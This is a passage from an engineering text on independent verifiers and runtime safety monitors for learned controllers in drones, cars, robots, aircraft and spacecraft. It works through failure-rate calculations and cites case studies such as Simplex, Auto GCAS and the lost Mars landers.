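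The company then needs a private test set that no supplier has seen. It can't reuse the photographs from the previous section if a candidate uses another sensor, because a verifier that relies on a heat camera can't be tested on ordinary photographs. The company stages the scenes again, 19,000 with someone standing or walking and 2,000 with someone lying down, and records each with an ordinary camera and a heat camera at once. Suppose the component again misses 50 people in the first group and 300 in the second.

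Two suppliers have met the disclosure terms. One offers a camera network, and the other offers a thermal camera with a small program that looks for warm shapes.

| | Camera network | Heat sensor |
|---|---|---|
| People missed when used alone, of 2,000 | 8 | 60 |
| The component's 50 standing or walking misses: also missed | 5 | 2 |
| The component's 300 lying misses: also missed | 90 | 12 |
| Dangerous drops left per 100,000 deliveries | 5.0 | 0.8 |
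| Empty yards wrongly rejected per 100,000 deliveries | 475 | 1,901 |

In 100,000 deliveries, the component misses 5 people who are standing or walking and 15 who are lying down. The remaining dangerous drops are therefore

camera network: 5 × 5/50 + 15 × 90/300 = 5.0

heat sensor: 5 × 2/50 + 15 × 12/300 = 0.8

Using the heat sensor as the verifier for this component leaves about a sixth as many dangerous drops as using the camera network. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the network, because it finds 99.6% of people and the sensor finds 97%. However, the network tends to miss the same people as the component. The sensor makes more than seven times as many errors, but nearly all of them are on people whom the component has already detected, and these cause no harm because the drone keeps its parcel anyway.

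With the same kind of confidence limits as before, the heat sensor leaves at most about 1.7 dangerous drops and the network at least about 3.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The estimates depend on the test conditions. If the company staged its scenes only on cool mornings, it would learn nothing about detecting people lying on warm grass, where a heat camera may fail.

The heat sensor also wastes 1,426 more trips, or about 340 for each additional dangerous drop it prevents. At 10 dollars a trip, preventing each of those drops costs about 3,400 dollars. The company would probably accept that cost if a falling parcel could seriously injure someone, but it might not if the parcels were as light as letters.

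The company might also buy both. The value of adding the camera network depends on how many of the people missed by both the component and the heat sensor it would catch, and the test contains only 14 such people. Even if the camera network caught all 14, its miss rate on such cases could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. Each good verifier makes the next one harder to evaluate, because fewer failures remain to test it on. The company would have to work out what the 14 cases have in common, then stage many more like them.

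When a buyer tests many candidate verifiers on the same scenes and picks the best, part of the winner's score will be due to luck. The buyer should therefore keep some scenes back and use them only to measure the winner.

The company must repeat the joint test after every update to either device. Suppose its engineers retrain the component and halve its dangerous errors, from 20 to 10 per 100,000 deliveries. The new version recognises most people lying on the grass but has begun to miss some people in thick winter coats, who give off little heat. If the unchanged heat sensor therefore misses 15% of the new version's errors, 1.5 dangerous drops remain per 100,000 deliveries, almost twice as many as before the update.

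Nuclear engineers met this problem when digital equipment began to replace older parts. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) concluded that engineers had to redo the safety evaluation if digital components could invalidate the independence assumptions behind a plant's original licence. Any retraining of a neural network could also invalidate such assumptions.

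### The objection that a second component adds trouble

Some engineers would rather spend the money on one good component. The NRC study found that other industries rarely depended on deliberate diversity, partly because they relied on high-quality development and had limits on size, weight, power and cost. Some accepted a certain amount of risk. A heat camera has to fit on the drone and draws power from the same battery. It can also break, and it needs its own updates, each followed by another joint test.

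The golf cart shows how a safety function can create a hazard. Bloomfield and colleagues found that the measured distance to a stationary object varied from frame to frame, so an object at a safe distance sometimes registered as too close. A single such reading triggered a braking instruction, and the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. They suggested braking only after several consecutive braking signals. That would reduce false alarms but also delay braking when the danger was real.

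Parts that should be independent can also interfere with each other. If the heat camera's software runs on the flight computer and freezes it, the drone loses both the verifier and the flight computer. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that engineers must look for these cascading failures, in which one part's failure causes another's, as well as for common causes. The obvious remedies are to run the verifier on a separate processor and to treat no response from it as "not clear".

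These objections are sound, so the comparison should include the new failures. The heat sensor prevents about 19 dangerous drops in 100,000 deliveries. To do as well without a verifier, the component would have to reduce its dangerous errors by a factor of 25, which may well cost more than a heat camera. But if the extra weight or software made one more drone in 100,000 crash, the company would have to weigh that crash against the 19 prevented drops, and over a crowded street the crash might matter more.

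A verifier that differs from the component only in name is often not worth adding. A second network that uses the same data, labels and camera costs nearly as much to maintain as one that makes different errors, but it stops few of the component's mistakes and adds false rejects of its own. The case against adding a verifier also weakens as the verifier becomes simpler, because a short program introduces fewer faults and engineers can check most of it directly.

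## A simple checker guarding a learned controller

A second camera network used as a verifier has to find people, which is as hard for it as for the component it checks. Engineers can also have a complex learned component perform the task and a much simpler checker that only detects danger and switches to a backup. The checker for a self-driving car, for example, only has to determine whether the car can still stop.

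### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version of this design is the Simplex architecture. Control engineers first used it to try out new, complex controllers on machines where a mistake would be dangerous. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied it to neural networks. It works in a loop:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a motor command.
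2. A monitor reads the state of the machine, for example its position and speed, and works out whether a backup controller could still keep it safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the monitor disconnects the learned controller and the backup takes over. The backup is a conventional controller that engineers can verify, and it may do no more than brake.
4. Once the machine is well away from danger, the monitor can hand control back.

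The monitor checks whether the machine can still be brought to a safe state, whereas a plausibility rule checks whether an output is physically possible. The monitor doesn't need information about how the network computed its output.

The recoverable set is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the machine safe. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a wall five metres away has already left this set, because no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup while the car is still inside the set. Engineers can rarely calculate the exact set, so they use a smaller one that they can show lies within it. If they make it much too small, the backup will keep interrupting the learned controller unnecessarily.

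### When a car has to switch

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*. When the backup takes over, it cuts the power at once, but the brakes need a reaction time *t* before they slow the car at a rate *b*. The car travels v × t before the brakes work and v²/(2b) while they do, so it is recoverable if

d > v × t + v²/(2b)

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 metres to stop.

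A monitor that waited until the distance was 27 metres could be too late, because it checks only at intervals. Say it checks every T = 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller can accelerate at up to a = 3 m/s² between checks. By the next check, the car could have moved 1.5 metres closer and reached 15.3 metres per second. The monitor should therefore leave the learned controller in charge only if the car would still be recoverable then:

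d > (v × T + ½ × a × T²) + v′ × t + v′²/(2b), where v′ = v + a × T

With these numbers, the three parts are 1.5, 4.6 and 23.4 metres, so the monitor switches below 29.5 metres. If the distance sensor can be wrong by a metre, the limit rises to 30.5 metres. The sensor's range must be at least as long as this limit. With an accurate sensor whose range is only 25 metres, the car would have to stay below about 13.6 metres per second.

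The rule fits in a few lines of code and uses no images, labels or training data, but it depends on a sensor that measures *d* correctly and on a value of *b* that suits the road.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing the controller

Simplex takes control away from the learned controller. Other methods leave it in charge and change only its unsafe actions.

One of these uses a control barrier function, a function B of the machine's state. As Henzinger and colleagues define it, B is zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. While B is zero or more, it must not fall faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as B does, so B never drops below zero. A safety filter then searches the actions that satisfy this limit for the one closest to the proposed action.

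For the car, ignoring delays, B can be the distance left over after braking: B = d − v²/(2b). If B may fall by at most its own value per second, the highest acceleration the filter allows is b × (B/v − 1). At 15 metres per second, this gives:

| Distance to the obstacle | Spare distance B | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 17.5 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | −2.5 m/s² (moderate braking) |
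| 22.5 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the learned controller commands 2 m/s² at 40 metres, the filter reduces this to 0.8 m/s². The Simplex monitor would allow the full 2 m/s² at that distance, but would brake hard later if the car kept approaching.

A shield usually works with a limited set of actions. Designers calculate in advance which actions are safe in each state, and the shield substitutes a safe action if the controller picks an unsafe one. For example, a warehouse robot about to enter an occupied square might be made to wait or turn. Use of the term varies, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* places shielding and Simplex-style switching in the same layer.

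*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the options for robots with small computers. A filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period. For some machines, engineers cannot guarantee that it will finish in time, or that any action will satisfy all the constraints. Blending, which mixes the two controllers' commands, gives smoother motion but is hard to prove safe because the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command steers the robot straight into it. Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex because its check is quick, although it switches between controllers more abruptly.

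### Multiplying by the chance that the checker is imperfect

A simple checker also makes it easier to calculate how often the whole system fails. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A and a simple channel B, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Here A is the learned controller, and B is the monitor together with its backup. Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000, and the chance that B contains any fault that could make it fail is 1 in 100. Then

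probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Multiplying the failure rates of two similar networks is a mistake, because both tend to fail on the same hard inputs. This multiplication is valid because the second number is the chance that B can fail at all, and not how often it fails. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
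2. If B has no faults, it never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail together with A, so Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
4. B either has a fault or it doesn't, whatever the next demand is. If A fails, that demand was probably a hard one, but this doesn't change the chance that B has a fault. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

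The worst-case assumption in step 3 replaces the covariance term that a calculation for two fallible versions of a program would need. After retraining the network, a company would have to estimate A's failure rate again but would not need a new joint test, because the bound holds wherever A's new errors occur.

Using the bound also requires less testing. About 3,000 realistic demands without a failure support the claim for A at 95% confidence, while testing a failure rate of one in 100,000 directly would take 300,000. The claim for B has to come mainly from analysing its design.

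The result averages over the checkers the company might have ended up with, but the company will own only one design. That design has a 99% chance of being perfect and preventing all of A's failures. If it is imperfect, in the worst case the system fails once in 1,000 demands, and every vehicle in the fleet has the same fault. A regulator may find that 1% chance harder to accept than the average suggests.

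### What the claim requires

Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody proposed claiming it was free of faults. Regulators instead required that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The hard-wired backup does much less, so a claim that it was perfect might have been believable.

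A checker is "perfect" here only if it never causes a critical failure, judged by what the safety requirements should have been rather than by what was written down. If the final tests reveal a single failure, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the channel has to be replaced.

A car's checker is unlikely to meet this definition on a public road. The braking rule above may be free of programming errors, but sooner or later the car will meet something that its sensor cannot detect. If the sensor counts as part of the checker, the chance that the checker is imperfect is close to 1, and the bound is hardly better than A's failure rate. The pair may still be much safer than A alone, but we can no longer use this argument to show it. The argument suits a reactor better, because engineers can describe the danger with a few temperatures and pressures. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in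 *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" checker, which may be easier to justify.

A checker can also meet its specification when the specification itself is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of pumping generated the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer discarded its alarms unless both pumping computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

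They conclude that a monitor should check what keeps the whole aircraft safe, such as how much fuel is in each tank. A monitor that checked each computer against that computer's requirements would repeat any mistake in them.

The assessors' confidence is the hardest premise to test. Littlewood and Rushby think it credible that a very simple, thoroughly analysed channel has a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such numbers. A formal proof helps less than it might seem to, because proof tools have bugs too.

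Doubts about A and B can also have a common source, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that would defeat both channels:

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ C + 0.001 × 0.01

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, which matches a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for common-cause claims. Adding C doubles the total to about two in 100,000. Even if better engineering reduced the product to one in 100 million, the total would still be about one in 100,000.

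Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, avoid choosing a value for C by adding together the assessors' doubts about their limits for A and B. If assessors are 95% sure of their limit for A and 90% sure of their limit for B, their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below the product of the two limits. However, 85% confidence may not satisfy a regulator.

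### Fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 is a simple checker that guards a complex controller, although here the controller is a human pilot. It predicts a crash using stored terrain data and the aircraft's position, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

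The system has to act late, because pilots sometimes fly towards the ground on purpose. In its first save, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second", according to the programme manager quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness under high acceleration. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots came round during the pull-up. A fixed minimum height would not work well, since pulling out of a fast, steep dive takes more height than pulling out of a shallow one.

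The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, a page by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory says that three-quarters of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The saves are good evidence that the system works, but checking the 98% figure would also require knowing how many such crashes happened despite it.

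The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, has flown with learned controllers. The US defence research agency DARPA (2023) reported that early flights against simulated opponents had no major problems but differed from simulation in some ways. The aircraft later practised dogfights against a crewed F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights, over 100,000 changes to lines of flight-critical software, and passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

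Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI independently, and DVIDS, the US military's media service, says they never had to during the dogfights. An aircraft at 1,200 miles per hour covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a safety pilot would have had very little time to react at the closest point. Breaking Defense reports that the team also programmed safety algorithms for the AI and added fail-safes. These accounts don't show how much of the safety came from the learned controller and how much from the safeguards around it. With only 21 flights, the true rate of necessary interventions could be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence, even if no safety pilot had intervened on any of them.

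In civil aviation, the standard practice ASTM F3269 covers this kind of design, called run-time assurance, in which monitors and backup functions keep a complex aircraft function within safe limits.

### A pendulum, a rover and a delivery robot

Nesti and colleagues built two systems to show what Simplex requires in practice. In one, a motor moves an arm to keep a pendulum balanced upright. The state is two angles and their rates of change. From these, the monitor calculates an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set.

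When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to a conventional controller, which restored the balance, and then handed control back to the network. The monitor calculated the index in less than a millionth of a second. Getting an output from the network took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, so the monitor also switches to the conventional controller if the output is late.

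The other system is a small rover that drives along a corridor. Its monitor uses lidar to measure the distance ahead and to each side, and enforces lower speed limits as the rover gets closer to an obstacle. At the closest range, the rover stops until a person allows it to continue. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the speed limits kept the rover from hitting the walls, and it finished the course without an emergency stop. The speed limits modify the network's commands instead of replacing them, so this version of Simplex works partly like a filter.

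These demonstrations show that the mechanism works on real machines, but the team provoked the failures and didn't measure how often the whole system fails. The team also reports that it was hard to isolate the safety software on the same computer, especially on the rover, where they had to split the sensors and network connections between two operating systems.

Jäger and colleagues tried to enlarge the recoverable set to give a learned controller more freedom. Their delivery robot must stay within one metre of its planned path. Whether a backup can bring it back depends on how sharply the path bends, and a set that works for every bend is small. So they calculated a separate set for each range of bends in advance, which took about 100 minutes per backup. While driving, the robot combines only the sets for the bends just ahead.

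The robot also had two backups, one slower with a larger recoverable set and one faster with a smaller set. In simulations with a deliberate steering fault, the robot was on average 44 centimetres off the path when a backup took over, compared with 41 centimetres with only the slower backup and 39 with only the faster one. The gain is modest, but the robot stayed within the one-metre limit in all these runs.

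Other work in 2026 applies the same design to foundation models, large general-purpose models that can interpret scenes and instructions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes letting them help with perception and planning but not control the machine directly, while a Simplex layer monitors the lower-level learned controller. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the proposal. Grosvenor and colleagues describe their company's system, in which learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision. Parts of this system are still research goals for reactor control.

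### Where the approach is weakest

**Shared perception.** Even a perfect braking rule can fail if it receives the wrong distance. On the rover, the network and the monitor use the same lidar distances, so both would miss a glass door that the lidar misses. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, such errors belong in C. If a shared sensor misses an obstacle on one demand in 10,000, the system fails at least that often, which is ten times the one in 100,000 calculated above.

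The usual remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, preferably one that measures distance directly without a learned component. Auto GCAS, for example, does not depend on what the pilot can see. If the monitor has to use learned perception, the foundation-model agenda recommends that the perception component report "unknown" when it is uncertain so the monitor can slow the machine down, but this doesn't help when the component is wrong but has high confidence.

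Some machines have no safe state they can enter at once. An aircraft cannot stop in midair, and a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitor that shuts down a faulty system only replaces a wrong action with no action, so something else has to take over. Engineers can choose a backup that aims for a condition the machine can hold for a while, such as a climb or a slow drive to the shoulder. They can also keep the machine out of situations it cannot recover from, for instance by limiting its speed to what its sensors allow. Neither remedy can recover a parcel once a drone has dropped it, so that check has to come before the release.

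Near the edge of the recoverable set, control could switch between the network and the backup many times a second, which causes jerky motion and wears out parts. Engineers prevent this by setting a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away. Nesti and colleagues switched to the backup when the pendulum's index reached 1 and back to the network only when it fell below 0.1. This keeps the backup in control for longer, which reduces performance.

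Unnecessary interventions are also hazardous. If a monitor checks ten times a second, even one false alarm per million checks would brake the car needlessly about every 28 hours. Littlewood and Rushby include the harm from such errors in the total risk. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

The recoverable set is accurate only if the physical model behind it is accurate. Suppose the monitor is designed for a car that can brake at 5 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s². If the monitor still switches at 29.5 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s. It should have switched at about 53 metres.

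Jäger and colleagues had this problem with their robot. In a simulation that matched their equations, the monitor had to predict only one control period ahead, or 0.05 seconds. On the real robot, that was far too short, because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip. The table shows the combined results of their trials on circular paths with deliberate faults.

| Prediction | Interventions by a backup | Times the robot broke the one-metre limit | Largest distance from the path |
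|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

With a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, the robot then drove an outdoor course three times under a trained network and never strayed more than 41 centimetres from the path. But the team found a suitable prediction time by experiment, so their mathematical proof no longer guarantees safety on the real robot. The 70 interventions without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of about 4%.

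Engineers can calculate the recoverable set for the worst conditions they expect, or include effects such as wheel slip in the equations, as Jäger and colleagues plan to do. If they assumed a wet road, the car would brake more than 20 metres earlier than necessary on a dry one. The checker could instead measure the road's grip and adjust, but the extra sensor and code would make it harder to claim that the checker has no faults.

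## Where to place a check before an action that cannot be undone

A Simplex monitor can hand control to a backup at any time while the machine can still recover. But some actions cannot be undone, such as dropping a parcel, cutting a lander's engines or sending a beam of radiation into a patient. A check on such an action is useful only if it finishes before the action becomes irreversible.

### Irreversibility and severity

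An action is irreversible to the extent that people cannot restore what it changed soon enough to matter and with effort and expense they would accept. A drone that leaves a parcel at the wrong door can make a second flight to retrieve it. A robot gripper that closes on a hand can open again, but it must do so before it breaks any bones.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines reversibility for software agents, and the definition is useful for machines too. An action counts as exactly restorable only if someone has fully recorded the earlier state, the agent can restore it alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A hospital can undo a wrong dose entry in a treatment file by restoring a backup, but not after the treatment machine has acted on the file.

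Restoring the old state can also do new damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a saved copy, they recovered the original but erased what another person had written since. A robot arm that retraces its path to undo a mistake could hit someone who has stepped into the space it left.

Severity is a separate question, because an action that people can undo may still do serious harm in the meantime.

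| | Minor harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | Parcel left at the wrong door | Robot arm pinning someone, if it lets go in time |
| Cannot be undone | Parcel flattens a tulip | Parcel falls on a sleeping child |

Sorting actions by severity alone would group the two cases on the right together, although a stop button helps in only one of them. Sorting by reversibility takes judgement. A reviewer who worked with AI suggestions agreed with Waghmare and Sufi's draft classes for only 75 of 148 software tools, partly because of different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery. The drone company should therefore write down who would undo each action, and how.

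Physical actions are often harder to undo than they look. In *HarnessPAI* (2026), a simulated robot grasped an object wrongly, changed the scene and then could not complete its task. Restarting the robot's program would not have put the object back.

### The commit point

The commit point is the last moment when someone can still stop an action or avoid its harm. For every take-off, pilots calculate this point as a speed. Above that speed, the aircraft can no longer stop on the remaining runway, so the crew continues even if an engine fails.

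A verifier can prevent harm only if

sensing time + checking time + stopping time < time left until the commit point

Suppose the drone hovers 5 metres above the lawn with the parcel hanging from a latch. The commit point is the moment the latch opens, not the moment the parcel lands and does its damage, because nothing can catch the parcel once it is released. The drone needs 0.10 seconds to take a picture and pass it on, 0.15 seconds to check it and 0.05 seconds to lock the latch, so it must take the picture at least 0.30 seconds before the latch is due to open. Each of these figures should be the longest time that the step can take. If the check occasionally takes 0.4 seconds because the processor is busy, a design based on the usual 0.15 seconds will sometimes drop the parcel before the check finishes.

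If the check happens much earlier, its evidence will be too old by the time the parcel lands. The drone takes its picture 0.3 seconds before the release, and the parcel takes about one second to fall, so 1.3 seconds pass between the picture and the impact. A child running at 5 metres per second covers 6.5 metres in that time, so the verifier has to confirm that nobody is within 6.5 metres of the landing spot. If the drone took its picture three seconds before the release, the clear area would have to reach 20 metres in every direction, and few gardens are that big.

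### When the risk is worth taking

Even a verifier that answers in time leaves some risk. The usual decision rule is to go ahead only if

probability of harm, given the evidence × loss if it happens < cost of waiting or aborting

Suppose that one in ten parcels dropped on an occupied yard injures someone, and that the company counts an injury as a loss of $1 million. Each drop on an occupied yard then has an expected loss of $100,000, while flying home costs $10. The company should drop the parcel only if the chance that the yard is occupied is below 1 in 10,000.

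The chances below follow from the earlier test, in which a heat sensor checked the learned component's "clear" answers.

| Evidence | Chance that the yard is occupied | Expected loss from dropping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component answers "clear", no verifier | 1 in 4,750 | $21 | Fly home |
| Component and heat sensor both answer "clear" | 1 in 116,000 | $0.86 | Drop |
| Component answers "clear", heat sensor "not clear" | 1 in 100 | $1,000 | Fly home |

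If the drone relied on the component alone, it should never deliver anything. The heat sensor makes the service worthwhile by separating the yards into a large group that is safe enough for delivery and a small group that isn't.

The answer is sensitive to the estimates. If an injury counted as a loss of 10 million dollars, the expected loss after two "clear" answers would be 8.60 dollars, just below the cost of a wasted trip. But the test results are consistent with up to 1.7 missed people per 100,000 deliveries, compared with the estimate of 0.8. At that upper limit the expected loss would be about 18 dollars, and a cautious company would want a better verifier before it dropped anything.

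Waiting usually costs much less than aborting, so it should be evaluated separately. If hovering for another five seconds uses 5 cents of battery, another look is worth taking if it removes at least about 6% of the remaining 86 cents of risk. A second picture from the same camera might not reduce the risk even that much, because whatever hid the person probably still hides them five seconds later.

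The rule also treats all losses as if one party bore them. Here the company saves 10 dollars while the person in the yard takes the risk, so a regulator has reason to limit the probability of harm regardless of the result of the calculation.

### Moving the commit point

Engineers can often make the check easier by changing the action. The drone could lower the parcel on a line at half a metre per second. In the 0.30 seconds needed to notice a person and stop, the parcel would descend 15 centimetres, and the drone could then wind it back up. Opening the hook would still be irreversible, but the drone would do so only once the parcel was resting on the ground and could not fall.

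The winch adds weight, the drone has to hover for ten seconds during the descent, and the line can snag on a branch. The drone also has to check before it lowers the parcel, during the descent and before it opens the hook. Passing each check doesn't guarantee that the whole sequence is safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models and found that the guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short sequences.

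Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, tested continued checking on a simulated 30-tonne excavator that digs up a load, swings it across and dumps it at an approved site. In the tests, the operator closed the site after the movement had begun. When the software checked its permission only at the start, the excavator dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil on the closed site. When the software rechecked every hundredth of a second, the excavator dumped nothing if the closure came before the dumping phase, and at most 0.33 cubic metres if it came during that phase. The swing can be reversed, but dumping becomes gradually irreversible as the soil falls.

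How the excavator stopped also mattered. Freezing its intended position spilled slightly less soil, at most 0.24 cubic metres. But when it froze during the swing, the swing drive reached 102% of its normal torque limit and the machine took up to 6.3 seconds to settle. A planned stop that slowed the arm smoothly and curled the bucket back reached 74% of the limit and took 2.1 seconds.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues also give a version of the timing condition. If the operator withdraws permission at time *t*, the stop is in place by

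t + interval between checks + time to calculate and install the stop

The machine then needs time to come to rest. The simulation paused the excavator while the software calculated the stop, but a real machine would have kept moving during that calculation and might have spilled more.

### Fresh evidence, and two lost Mars landers

A check just before the commit point adds little if it relies on the same stored information as the decision it is checking. Two spacecraft crashed, or almost certainly crashed, because their software relied on incorrect information about where they were. Neither fault involved a learned component, but a trained model can produce such an error just as easily.

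NASA's Mars Polar Lander went silent as planned before its descent on 3 December 1999 and never resumed contact. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor that would detect touchdown and trigger the shutdown of the descent engines. The sensors could also give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded high above the surface. The software was supposed to ignore any signal from before it began checking for touchdown, at a height of about 40 metres. Instead it kept the false signal and would have shut down the engines as soon as the lander reached that height. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* puts the resulting impact at about 50 miles per hour.

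The lander sent no data during its descent, so the investigators could not rule out other causes. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) nevertheless expresses "little doubt" about this cause. It also reports that, before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts had identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. The contractor's description of the software's design and testing had satisfied them, but the software didn't work as described.

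A fresh reading of the leg sensors at 40 metres would probably have shown no contact. The software could also have rejected a "landed" signal from the legs while the lander's radar still showed that it was above the ground. The radar check is stronger because it would also catch a stuck leg sensor.

The European lander Schiaparelli had such a second source in October 2016, and its software detected the conflict. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports that when the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The software used the maximum rate for too long when adding up the rotation, so it calculated that the lander was almost upside down, an error of about 165 degrees.

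The software calculated altitude by multiplying the radar's distance to the ground by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a true distance of 4 kilometres would become an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres. The radar data failed a comparison with the motion sensors' estimates for more than five seconds. The designers had expected any such conflict to come from a faulty radar, but they also knew that the lander could not land without radar. The software therefore used the radar data anyway after five seconds, without checking the estimated tilt.

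The Schiaparelli lander's software released the parachute because it estimated that the lander was below ground. It then switched the thrusters off after 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at about 540 km/h.

Tolker-Nielsen recommends rules that would have taken a few lines of code: altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second. But a lander that keeps its parachute and never fires its engines also crashes, so a check that blocks an action like this release needs an alternative action to go with it. The inquiry board believed that the equipment on board could still have produced a landing, for instance if the software had used the radar to correct its estimate of the tilt.

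### Permissions that expire

The drone's designers can connect the verifier to the latch in two ways. The verifier could send "stop" when it detects a person, or the latch could stay locked until the verifier sends "clear". The two designs behave the same when everything works, but if the verifier crashes, the first drops the parcel unchecked while the second keeps it. The second design is safer, but if the verifier fails to respond once in 1,000 times, it wastes about 95 extra trips in 100,000 deliveries.

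*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, lists what a system should establish before it turns a proposed action into a hardware command: that its information about the world is reliable, that the action is physically possible and within the limits of the task, and that investigators will be able to reconstruct the decision later.

A permission that was right when the verifier gave it can be wrong by the time the machine acts on it. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that decides to restart a factory conveyor. While the command waits for confirmation, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command then arrives without error and restarts the conveyor.

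In D'Agati and colleagues' design, each command carries an expiry time and a list of the conditions it depends on. Software checks these just before passing the command on. They found that even this late check left a gap, because it used a copy of the plant's state. It could miss a pause that came between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after submission. The gap closed only when the controller that operates the equipment did the checking, and only for conditions that controller tracks.

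A simple test of whether the line is running will pass if the operator has paused and resumed the line, although something may have changed in between. D'Agati and colleagues therefore gave the state a version number that rises with every change, so the controller can refuse a command based on an older version. With one number for the whole plant, unrelated changes cancelled up to 100% of valid commands. Tying the number to what a command depends on avoided this. These results come from prototypes with software controllers, and the check confirms only that the stated assumptions still hold, not that the action is safe.

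The drone's "clear" could carry the same kind of conditions. It might be valid only for half a second, for one drop, and while the drone stays within half a metre of where it took the picture. The small controller inside the latch should test these conditions, because a check made further from the latch leaves time for the yard or the drone to change before the latch opens.

Conditions that are too strict make the machine refuse legitimate work. When Heydari Shahna and colleagues required the excavator to be in exactly the position the software had approved, the system rejected 24 of 120 legitimate commands after the tool tip had drifted by 4 millimetres. With a tolerance of 10 millimetres, it accepted all 120, and still none of 552 simulated attacks started an unauthorised movement. The team designed those attacks, so this result shows that the mechanism works as intended but doesn't give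 a failure rate for real use.

### Did the stop take effect?

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) distinguishes between a cancellation that somebody has requested, one that the robot has accepted and one that is complete. A program can receive a normal reply to its cancel command while the arm is still moving. A missing reply is just as ambiguous, because a command that timed out may have run anyway, and repeating it could perform the action twice.

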